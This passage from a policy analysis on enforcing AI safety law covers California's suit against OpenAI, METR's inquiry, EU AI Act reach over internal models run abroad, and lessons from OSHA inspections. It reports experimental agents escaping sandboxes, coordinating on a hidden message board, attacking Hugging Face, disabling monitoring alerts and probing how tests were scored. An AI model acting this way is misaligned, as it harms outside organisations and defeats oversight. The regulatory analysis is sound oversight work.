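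This duty can begin after a developer has already deleted relevant records of internal use. OpenAI could probably foresee a lawsuit by 20 July, when it realized that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer in that position that deleted its logs after 30 days would already have lost all logs from before 20 June, including those from around 26 May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed agents getting onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes those events, so at least some of its records survived.

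### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report. He served a subpoena on the company on 30 September. The state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

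The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed others. Plaintiffs in California commonly include unnamed defendants so they can add people or companies whose involvement they discover after filing.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both its own research systems and Hugging Face's. The state's case depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand and what it told people, and no court has yet ruled on either.

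The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment they could break out of. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

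Most of the complaint concerns testing, but part of it deals with internal use. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that Bonta cited a report from OpenAI in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring itself. The state learned about this because OpenAI published the report.

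If the state's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators. The comparison may not be exact, because the company and the state could count an escape involving many agents differently. The state could use the gap to argue that OpenAI's public account was misleading, but the gap does not show that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, because developers have no general duty to publish every loss of control.

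According to the state, OpenAI also withheld records. The California Attorney General says the company responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. If the description is fair, the best-placed official in the country had obtained few of the internal records that a case about internal use would need. But companies often dispute a subpoena's scope and hand over documents in stages, and 47 days is a short time for a large request.

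OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organizations, and that it would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. In the statements quoted by Boone and by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he doesn't address the figure of 80 or say which records OpenAI handed over.

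Discovery could settle some of these disputes. For example, the state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's timeline, it detected suspicious activity on its systems a day before it linked that activity to Hugging Face. Its security alerts and staff messages from that week should show who knew what and when.

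### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The caption does not cite SB 53, and none of Boone, Johnson or Smalley mentions a claim under it. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

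| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A breach of a duty in the act, such as following the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A substantial, unreasonable interference with a public right |
| Exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus restitution | The cost of removing the danger |
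| Court orders | None in the act | To stop the practice | To remove the danger |
| Time limit for penalties | Probably one year, under the state's general rule | Four years | No penalties |

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the act requires reports only of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This slightly overstates the act's limits, because the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, and the exclusion for tests applies only to that kind of incident. But nobody died in the attack, and OpenAI could argue that any deception happened inside a test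 designed to provoke it.

The state could have claimed that OpenAI broke its own framework, but this would have been harder to prove because OpenAI words its promises loosely. Even a promise that looks firm can depend on a technical judgment. For example, OpenAI's defense of its GPT-5.3-Codex release depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods, but Fortune reported that the company had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Even if the state obtained every test result in discovery, each side's experts could still disagree about what the results meant.

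A competent lawyer might choose the older laws anyway, since they allow the state to seek an injunction, and Bonta is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The leading case so far is weak evidence that SB 53 is useless, but it suggests the act added little the state needed. That counts against the act as a way to police internal use, because an attack by an unreleased model is close to the danger legislators had in mind.

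As with SB 53, the total fine depends on how the court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, the maximum would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, or $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack did.

A nuisance claim can lead to larger payments, but it can take years. In a suit that began in 2000, California counties and cities won an order requiring three companies to pay $1.15 billion toward removing lead paint from homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Lead paint had harmed many people, whereas Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, so California will have to persuade the court that the nuisance is the continuing danger from OpenAI's experiments. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's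 Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these experiments.

Bonta may have another source of leverage. Shopifreaks reports that when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The agreement binds only OpenAI, but depending on its terms, it could be closer to the running example than SB 53 is, because it requires a review whatever the company promises in its framework.

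*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the act broadened to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover another Hugging Face attack, but not a model that works unattended on its developer's own cluster.

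Other states have relied on similarly general laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, citing public nuisance and the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI never offered it to the public. Officials who make that mistake could easily overlook the separate problem of models that companies use only internally.

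### METR's technical investigation

A subpoena can produce thousands of pages of agent transcripts, but someone still has to work out what the agents were doing. OpenAI brought in METR to study this, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026.

METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said, according to KQED, that the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR concluded instead that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is looking for the scoring rules.

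Headwaters Wire reports that California's lawyers later used the same figures, 1,200 and 700. A technical inquiry can therefore help a prosecutor even if the investigators never consider whether anyone broke the law.

METR's title describes the investigation as brief and limits it to the agents. Investigating people, for example to learn whether managers ignored warnings or whether the company's public statements were true, may require internal emails and sworn testimony, which METR could not compel. METR worked with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company. In a case like the running example, investigators with METR's skills could read the model's overnight commands and judge whether it had been doing real work, but somebody would first have to invite them.

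### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, began investigating AI developers in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The commission has not announced any finding against either company.

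Like California, the commission is using a general law that does not mention AI. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can impose an order that typically lasts 20 years and fine the company for breaking it. Orders on data security often require regular outside assessments. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating that order.

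Unlike the state AI laws, an order of this kind could put a company under close supervision after a first finding. If it required a developer to keep dated records of every internal model and show them to an outside assessor, the assessor would probably catch the next late review. The commission would still need a reason to impose the order. It is hard to call a skipped review unfair if it harmed no consumer, and the commission could call it deceptive only if the developer had told the public something that turned out to be false.

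### What private lawsuits uncover

Private plaintiffs can use discovery as well. The writers who sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books knew about one collection of pirated texts, with nearly 200,000 titles. Evidence in the case showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. Judge William Alsup set out what the company took and when in a June 2025 ruling. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The case concerned copyright rather than safety, but it shows that a court can establish when a company did something on its own computers, even years later.

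Discovery has also produced records of safety decisions, though the best-known example comes from a suit brought by a state. New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children and obtained employees' messages and emails, some of which are quoted in a filing made public in January 2026. The state alleges they show that Mark Zuckerberg rejected limits that safety staff wanted on romantic chatbots for minors. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively.

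Before discovery, plaintiffs have much less evidence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week. It supports this with quotes from OpenAI's safety researchers and another employee. Discovery could produce the test schedule itself, if the case gets that far.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but private plaintiffs may be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Courts have let them use that law to sue over breaches of statutes they could not enforce directly. A plaintiff must have lost money or property, though an organization that diverted staff to deal with the problem may qualify. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are using this law to seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They say that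 after July, developers investigated thousands of other cyberattacks and losses of control. If the case survives the companies' objections, discovery could extend to four developers that California hasn't sued.

### Whether to wait for an incident

Investigations after an incident can examine a company more closely than any power in the state AI laws allows, but they are slow. California courts aim to finish ordinary civil cases within two years, so a judgment against OpenAI could come in late 2028, several generations of models after the attack. Companies may react much sooner. Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that it was creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. According to Headwaters Wire, it also paused training of its most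 capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October. OpenAI announced the August changes and the pause before Bonta served his subpoena, though his investigation was already public when the pause began. Embarrassment over the attack, and perhaps the expectation of legal trouble, may have influenced OpenAI more than any formal demand did.

Enforcing rules only after incidents also puts the most pressure on companies that find and admit their mistakes. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, though others may have had them too. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because a developer that monitors its agents badly will know of fewer escapes and have fewer to disclose. Regular inspections or a duty to report every escape would reduce this unfairness.

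The running example would give investigators nothing to start from, since no victim or customer complained and no agent left the cluster. It might still come to light later by accident. Suppose the same model broke into another company's systems in August, and the Attorney General subpoenaed every record of its use since training. The job records could show that the model started work on 3 March, three weeks before the head of safety signed the review. If the company deleted its usage logs after 30 days, the state would need the engineers' testimony to prove that nobody was watching the model. If the one-year limit applies, the state would have until the following March to seek a penalty under SB 53. Since the state could sue over the break-in, its lawyers might use the late signature only as evidence that the company was careless.

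## Internal AI work carried out abroad

A developer can run a new model on computers in one country while its engineers work in another. A regulator then has to show that its law covers what happened, get the evidence and collect any fine. It may solve one of these problems without solving the others. For example, its law may cover conduct abroad that it can't prove.

### The running example, moved overseas

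Frontier developers have planned large data centers overseas. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. In July 2025 it announced Stargate Norway, near Narvik, which the cloud company Nscale and the industrial group Aker would build. The Norwegian site was meant to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. In November 2025 xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Such plans often change, and none of the announcements shows that a developer will run unreleased models at these sites.

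Suppose the team and the head of safety in the running example still work in San Francisco, but the cluster belongs to the company's subsidiary in Norway or Abu Dhabi, and the engineers connect to it remotely.

### What ties a developer to a state law

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, not by where its offices or chips are. But California's courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In Sullivan v. Oracle (2011), the California Supreme Court applied the state's overtime law to visiting employees' work in California, but refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime they had worked in other states.

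In the running example, moving the chips to Norway changes little because the important conduct is in California. The company made its promise there, the engineers launched the jobs from there, and the head of safety, who had not signed the review, was there too. If the company also moved the engineers and the head of safety abroad, the Attorney General would have to argue that the California parent broke its own published promise, regardless of where its staff were.

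A developer based in another state could resist more easily. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that affects how farmers elsewhere raise pigs, but that law applies to pork sold in California, and an internal model is not sold at all.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and the act does not specify whether a subsidiary counts as a third party. If a developer argued that its Norwegian subsidiary was a separate business, it might be admitting that it had deployed the model and had to publish a transparency report.

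New York's RAISE Act explicitly covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", as Kwon and Casper note. If one engineer in a New York office wrote some of the model's training code, the state could argue that the company developed it "in part" there. If nobody in New York worked on the model or used it, the act would not cover the three weeks. Selling the model to New Yorkers in August would bring it under the act, but the company would argue that this doesn't make its conduct in March a violation.

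Under a 2005 decision of the Illinois Supreme Court, the state's courts normally apply a state law only to events that happen "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, unless the legislature clearly intended the law to reach further. The case for applying Illinois law to a San Francisco team using chips in Norway would be weak, even after the framework duty begins in 2028.

### When the EU's AI Act covers a model used only in-house

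Under Article 2, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, the act applies to any company in the world that puts an AI system into service in the EU, but to the provider of a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the EU market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union", so a developer that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding tool has plausibly done so. It is less clear that the developer has placed the model inside the tool on the market, and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply only to models.

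Recital 97 of the EU AI Act counts a model as on the market once its developer puts it into service as part of a system. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly excludes these models from the exception.

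The European Commission's later guidelines, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* summarizes, also count a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service. A model that writes most of a developer's code might well meet that test. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

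In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) makes the fullest argument for covering internal models. Pistillo argues that a useful internal model nearly always becomes part of a system, so under Recital 97 it is on the market once staff in the EU use that system for their work. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the act would still cover internal systems built on weaker models.

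Pistillo reads the act's exemption for scientific research narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. Under this reading, the exemption could cover a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, but not a model that helps build the company's next commercial model. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, summarizes the same reading in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) but calls the question open.

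A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the act's definitions. It relies on the exclusion for research before release and on the definition of a provider as a company that places a model on the market by supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Together, these provisions suggest that the duties on models begin at release. The commentary calls this a structural loophole, though it accepts that the wording leaves room for argument.

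The definitions have more legal force than a recital, but they exclude only research, development and prototyping. A model that handles a company's payroll or maintains its products is doing none of these. Pistillo's reading is therefore stronger for models that do everyday work than for a model that only runs experiments, like the one in the running example. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the act.

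Even Pistillo's main argument requires someone to use the system "in the Union", and he notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret that phrase. The San Francisco team using chips in Abu Dhabi would be outside the EU whether the phrase refers to the location of the staff or of the chips. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area but not to the EU, so the act would apply there only once Norway and its partners have adopted it. After that, a developer worried about the act might prefer Abu Dhabi to Norway.

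The act also covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that lawmakers included this rule partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. In its guidelines on transparency, the Commission wrote that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not be enough on its own to bring a company under the act.

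Deliberately emailing results to a Dublin office is hardly incidental. But the rule on output applies to systems, and Recital 97 covers a model only when its developer puts a system into service or on the market. The email might therefore make the company responsible for the system without subjecting it to the duties on the model.

A later release in Europe would matter more. Pistillo points out that once the act covers a model, its developer must assess systemic risks across the model's whole life, including development before release. If the company released the model in the EU in August, the Commission could ask how it had managed those risks in March, wherever the chips were. Working abroad therefore shields a company from the act most when it never releases the model in Europe.

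### Where the records are and who can get them

In the overseas version of the example, the signed review and the engineers' messages are in San Francisco. The job records are first stored on the subsidiary's cluster, and the company that runs the site may hold power readings and bills.

A California court can order a company under its authority to produce records the company controls, even if they are stored abroad. The US Supreme Court held in the Aérospatiale case (1987) that American courts may do this even if a treaty offers another route and foreign law forbids the disclosure, though judges should weigh the other country's interests. A parent company usually controls the records of a subsidiary it fully owns. The company would also struggle to argue that it can't obtain job records that its engineers in San Francisco open every day.

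Records that only the site's operator holds are harder to get. California's Attorney General would probably have to ask a court in the country where the site is located for help. Norway has joined the Hague convention that covers such requests, but the United Arab Emirates has not.

Time zones create another difficulty. At 22:40 in San Francisco in early March, it is 07:40 the next morning in Norway and 10:40 in Abu Dhabi. The company could claim the subsidiary's staff were at work and watching the model. To disprove this, the state might need testimony from people a California court can't easily summon.

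The Commission can send formal requests to American developers and fine those that refuse, but it can't search an office in San Francisco. A non-EU provider must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, so officials have someone to contact. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered the summer's break-ins, including an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. The Commission evidently thinks it can ask about conduct largely outside Europe, though lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies.

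| Law | Does it cover the three weeks abroad? | Can officials get the records? | Can they collect a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably, because the company and the team are in San Francisco | Yes, through the parent company | Yes, from the parent company |
| New York RAISE Act | Only if someone partly developed or operated the model in New York | Probably, if the act applies | Yes, if the company has assets or income in reach |
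| Illinois SB 315 | Doubtful, even after 2028 | Probably, if the act applies | Yes, if the company has assets or income in reach |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful in Norway and unlikely in Abu Dhabi, unless the company releases the model in the EU | Mostly by demand, backed by fines | Yes, if the company has assets or income in Europe |

### How the United States gained access to Chinese audit records

Access to a valuable market can persuade a foreign government to open records it has kept closed. Since 2002, American law has required firms that audit companies listed in the United States to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. China refused full inspections of its audit firms, citing sovereignty and state secrets, and for years the companies they audited kept their American listings anyway.

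In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. In December 2021 the board determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put more than 150 companies at risk of a trading ban.

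China signed an agreement with the board in August 2022. Over nine weeks that autumn, more than 30 of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong, examining audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose which audits to inspect, saw complete files and questioned the firms' staff. In December the board withdrew its finding. Its 2023 reports identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, so the inspectors had not been shown only clean audits.

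The threat worked because it was credible, would take effect automatically, and fell on companies that China wanted to keep listed. The EU has part of this leverage. As The Next Web notes, the AI Act will mostly police non-European companies, and most of the largest developers want European customers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's market access as well as fine its developer. But the act has no automatic ban for a developer whose internal records officials can't check, and the American state laws give officials no power to keep a model off the market.

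For a site in the Gulf, the United States could instead enforce rules through its control over chip exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, subject to security and reporting requirements. A future license could require the site to keep job records and show them to American officials, a condition California could not impose itself.

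### Companies that sell nothing in the jurisdiction

Some companies respond to this kind of pressure by leaving. In August 2022, two weeks before China signed the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would give up their New York listings. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying. Once they left, the United States could no longer use the threat of a trading ban to put pressure on their auditors.

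European regulators have even less leverage over a company with no business in Europe. The Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a face database from internet photos. Clearview, an American company with no office in the EU, replied that it had no customers there either and that the decision was unenforceable. Other European regulators had already fined Clearview, and the Dutch regulator wrote that the company did not appear to have changed its conduct. Collecting such fines in the United States is difficult, and California's law on recognizing foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties.

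A developer that used its best models only for its own research could be in a similar position in Europe. It would have no sales for the Commission to restrict and perhaps no assets there to seize. The state laws have a different weakness in that their heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company that kept to that plan could train a very large model in Palo Alto, within the jurisdiction of California's courts, without having to write a safety framework under SB 53.

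## The comparison with workplace safety enforcement

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has enforced rules since 1971 on private premises that customers don't see, including factories, warehouses, offices and building sites. Someone who buys a chair can't tell whether the saw that cut it had a guard, and the same is true of a chatbot user whose developer may have skipped a risk review. OSHA also has far too few inspectors to visit most workplaces, so its record is evidence of what rules can achieve when most breaches go unseen.

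### How OSHA finds out what happens inside a workplace

Many of OSHA's standards are specific. A guardrail on a raised platform must be about 42 inches high, so an inspector with a tape measure can tell whether an employer has complied.

A 1992 standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals comes closest to the running example. Before bringing these chemicals into a new facility, the plant must complete a safety review confirming, among other things, that the equipment matches its design and the operators have had training. A plant that starts up three weeks before the review breaks the standard even if nothing leaks. The plant can't opt out of the review, but under SB 53 a company promises one only if it chooses to, and it can later drop the promise.

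The general duty clause applies to hazards that no standard covers. It requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer's own documents can prove that it recognized a hazard. After a killer whale drowned a SeaWorld trainer in 2010, a federal appeals court upheld OSHA's citation partly because the company's safety procedures and incident reports showed that it knew of the danger. Under a similar clause for AI, a developer's safety framework could be evidence that the developer recognized a risk. The clause probably wouldn't cover the running example, because the late review found nothing alarming.

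Employers must report a death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital admission within 24. Outside low-risk industries, most employers with more than ten workers must also keep a log of injuries, and a company executive must certify the yearly summary. Workers can complain to OSHA, which often asks the employer for an explanation by phone or fax instead of sending an inspector. OSHA made 24,162 of these inquiries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. An AI regulator could cheaply make the same kind of inquiry.

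Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, and the law makes it a crime to warn an employer without permission. OSHA gives these reasons for its federal inspections in fiscal 2025:

| Reason for inspection | Number | Share | Nearest equivalent for internal AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned by OSHA | 13,962 | 46% | None in the state laws |
| Complaint | 6,664 | 22% | An employee's tip |
| Referral | 6,079 | 20% | A report from a victim or another agency |
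| Death or catastrophe | 909 | 3% | A critical safety incident |
| Other | 2,659 | 9% | Various |

Nearly half of the inspections began without anyone reporting a problem. Planned inspections like these would matter most in the running example, where nobody complained or got hurt.

### The warrant rule in Marshall v. Barlow's

On 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to search the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no one had, and that the business had simply come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant.

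In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal by five votes to three. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes, so OSHA needs a warrant if the employer does not consent. But to get one, the agency doesn't have to show that it suspects a violation. It can show instead that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often it aims to inspect each industry. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the employer, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

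The Court recognized an exception for closely regulated industries with a long history of government supervision, such as liquor and firearms. AI developers have no such history, so a law that let inspectors enter their offices without consent would probably have to provide for warrants. This is a modest obstacle, because a plan to inspect every large frontier developer four times a year, choosing at random which weeks of records to examine, would be about as neutral as possible.

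The court also rejected OSHA's claim that it could examine a wide range of company documents without a warrant, and stressed the need to define the scope of such searches carefully. In AI inspections, the records matter more than the building, so a warrant would need to cover job records and signed reviews. The ruling leaves employees free to report what they see at work.

### Inspectors, intervals and fines

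EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* gives figures from a yearly report by the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions. In fiscal 2025, OSHA and its state partners had 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces. Federal inspectors would need 191 years to make one visit to every workplace they cover, up from 84 years in 1991.

OSHA's latest budget request counts 30,283 federal inspections that year and 38,335 by state programs. At that rate, each of the country's 12 million workplaces would be inspected once every 175 years on average. OSHA planned only 20,855 federal inspections for fiscal 2026, which would lengthen the average interval for workplaces under federal jurisdiction from 191 years to about 277.

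These averages understate enforcement at dangerous sites. About half of the federal inspections in fiscal 2025 were in construction, while many offices are never inspected. Congress has also restricted inspections of small employers in low-risk industries through a condition on OSHA's yearly funding. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that nearly 500 inspections over 14 months may have broken that condition, though OSHA attributed 23 of the 27 it has checked to coding errors. Lawmakers could use a similar funding condition to weaken an AI regulator's right to inspect without repealing it.

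OSHA's fines are small. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) lists maximums of $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. The average federal fine for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal 2025, EHS Today reports, and the median after a worker's death was $16,550. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about six times OSHA's highest.

OSHA also sets a deadline for fixing each hazard, and an employer that misses it can owe up to $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days. That could add nearly $500,000 to a small initial fine. The state AI laws have no similar penalty for a developer that leaves a faulty safeguard in place.

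### Evidence that inspections and publicity work

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency could have chosen but didn't. They matched each pair by industry, region and size. Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where injuries are high, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could make inspections look harmful.

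After the inspections, injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of those injuries fell 26%. The economists found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove companies out of business. They used workers' compensation claims to measure injuries, so the result did not depend on employers' injury logs, which can become more complete because of an inspection.

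In 2023 the same economists reported a similar result from a federal program that had also chosen some workplaces at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or about 9%. OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

The Californian study covered single-site companies in dangerous industries, and such companies differ greatly from a frontier developer. Both studies also measured what happens to workplaces after an inspector comes, so they don't show that the prospect of an inspection once in 191 years makes employers behave well.

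Publicity may extend the effect to employers that nobody has inspected. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. In a 2020 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Johnson compared the areas around workplaces with fines just above the cutoff to the areas around those with fines just below it. The cases were otherwise similar, so any difference was probably due to the publicity.

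A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seemed to worry mainly about how their own workers would react.

Publicizing violations might work well on AI developers, which compete for the same engineers and follow news about one another closely. But OSHA had to inspect a workplace and find violations before it could announce them. A press release can help each discovered breach deter other companies, but regulators have so far found hardly any breaches under the state AI laws. Johnson's estimate also comes from fines near the cutoff for issuing a press release, so it may not apply to a single late signature.

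The extra pollution inspections in Gujarat achieved much less than California's workplace safety inspections, perhaps because they rarely led to costly penalties. California's inspectors could fine employers and order them to fix the problems found, though the two programs differed in many other ways.

### Missing reports and retaliation

According to Occupational Health & Safety, the Labor Department's inspector general found that an average of 59% of workplaces failed to submit required yearly injury reports to OSHA between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which workplaces had to report, so it could not effectively pursue those that failed to. A state with ten large AI developers would easily notice if one didn't file a report, but it might not notice if a report left something out.

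Many injuries never enter the official figures. Employers reported about 3.1 million injuries and illnesses in 2024, while the AFL-CIO puts the true number in private industry at 5.0 million to 7.5 million a year. If the figures are comparable, employers report only about 40% to 60% of cases. The AFL-CIO campaigns for stricter enforcement, so the upper estimate deserves some caution. A skipped risk review at an AI developer leaves much less evidence than a broken arm, which leaves a patient, medical bills and often a compensation claim.

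Workers who report hazards often have little protection in practice. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act bars employers from retaliating against them, but the National Law Review notes that a worker has only 30 days to file a complaint. Federal courts have held that workers can't sue under section 11(c), so they depend on the Labor Department to bring the case. SB 53 is better in this respect because it lets covered employees sue.

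OSHA completed 2,688 section 11(c) cases in fiscal 2023, up from 1,740 in 2018. According to its budget request, pending retaliation cases under all 25 laws it handles were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before, but that is still a long wait for someone who has lost a job.

Few older whistleblower cases ended well for workers. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program* describes an audit of cases under section 11(c) and two other laws in the year to October 2009. OSHA found merit in only 2% of cases, while 77% were dismissed or withdrawn. These figures don't prove that most of the complaints were sound, but the audit also found that about 80% of the investigations had skipped at least one essential step.

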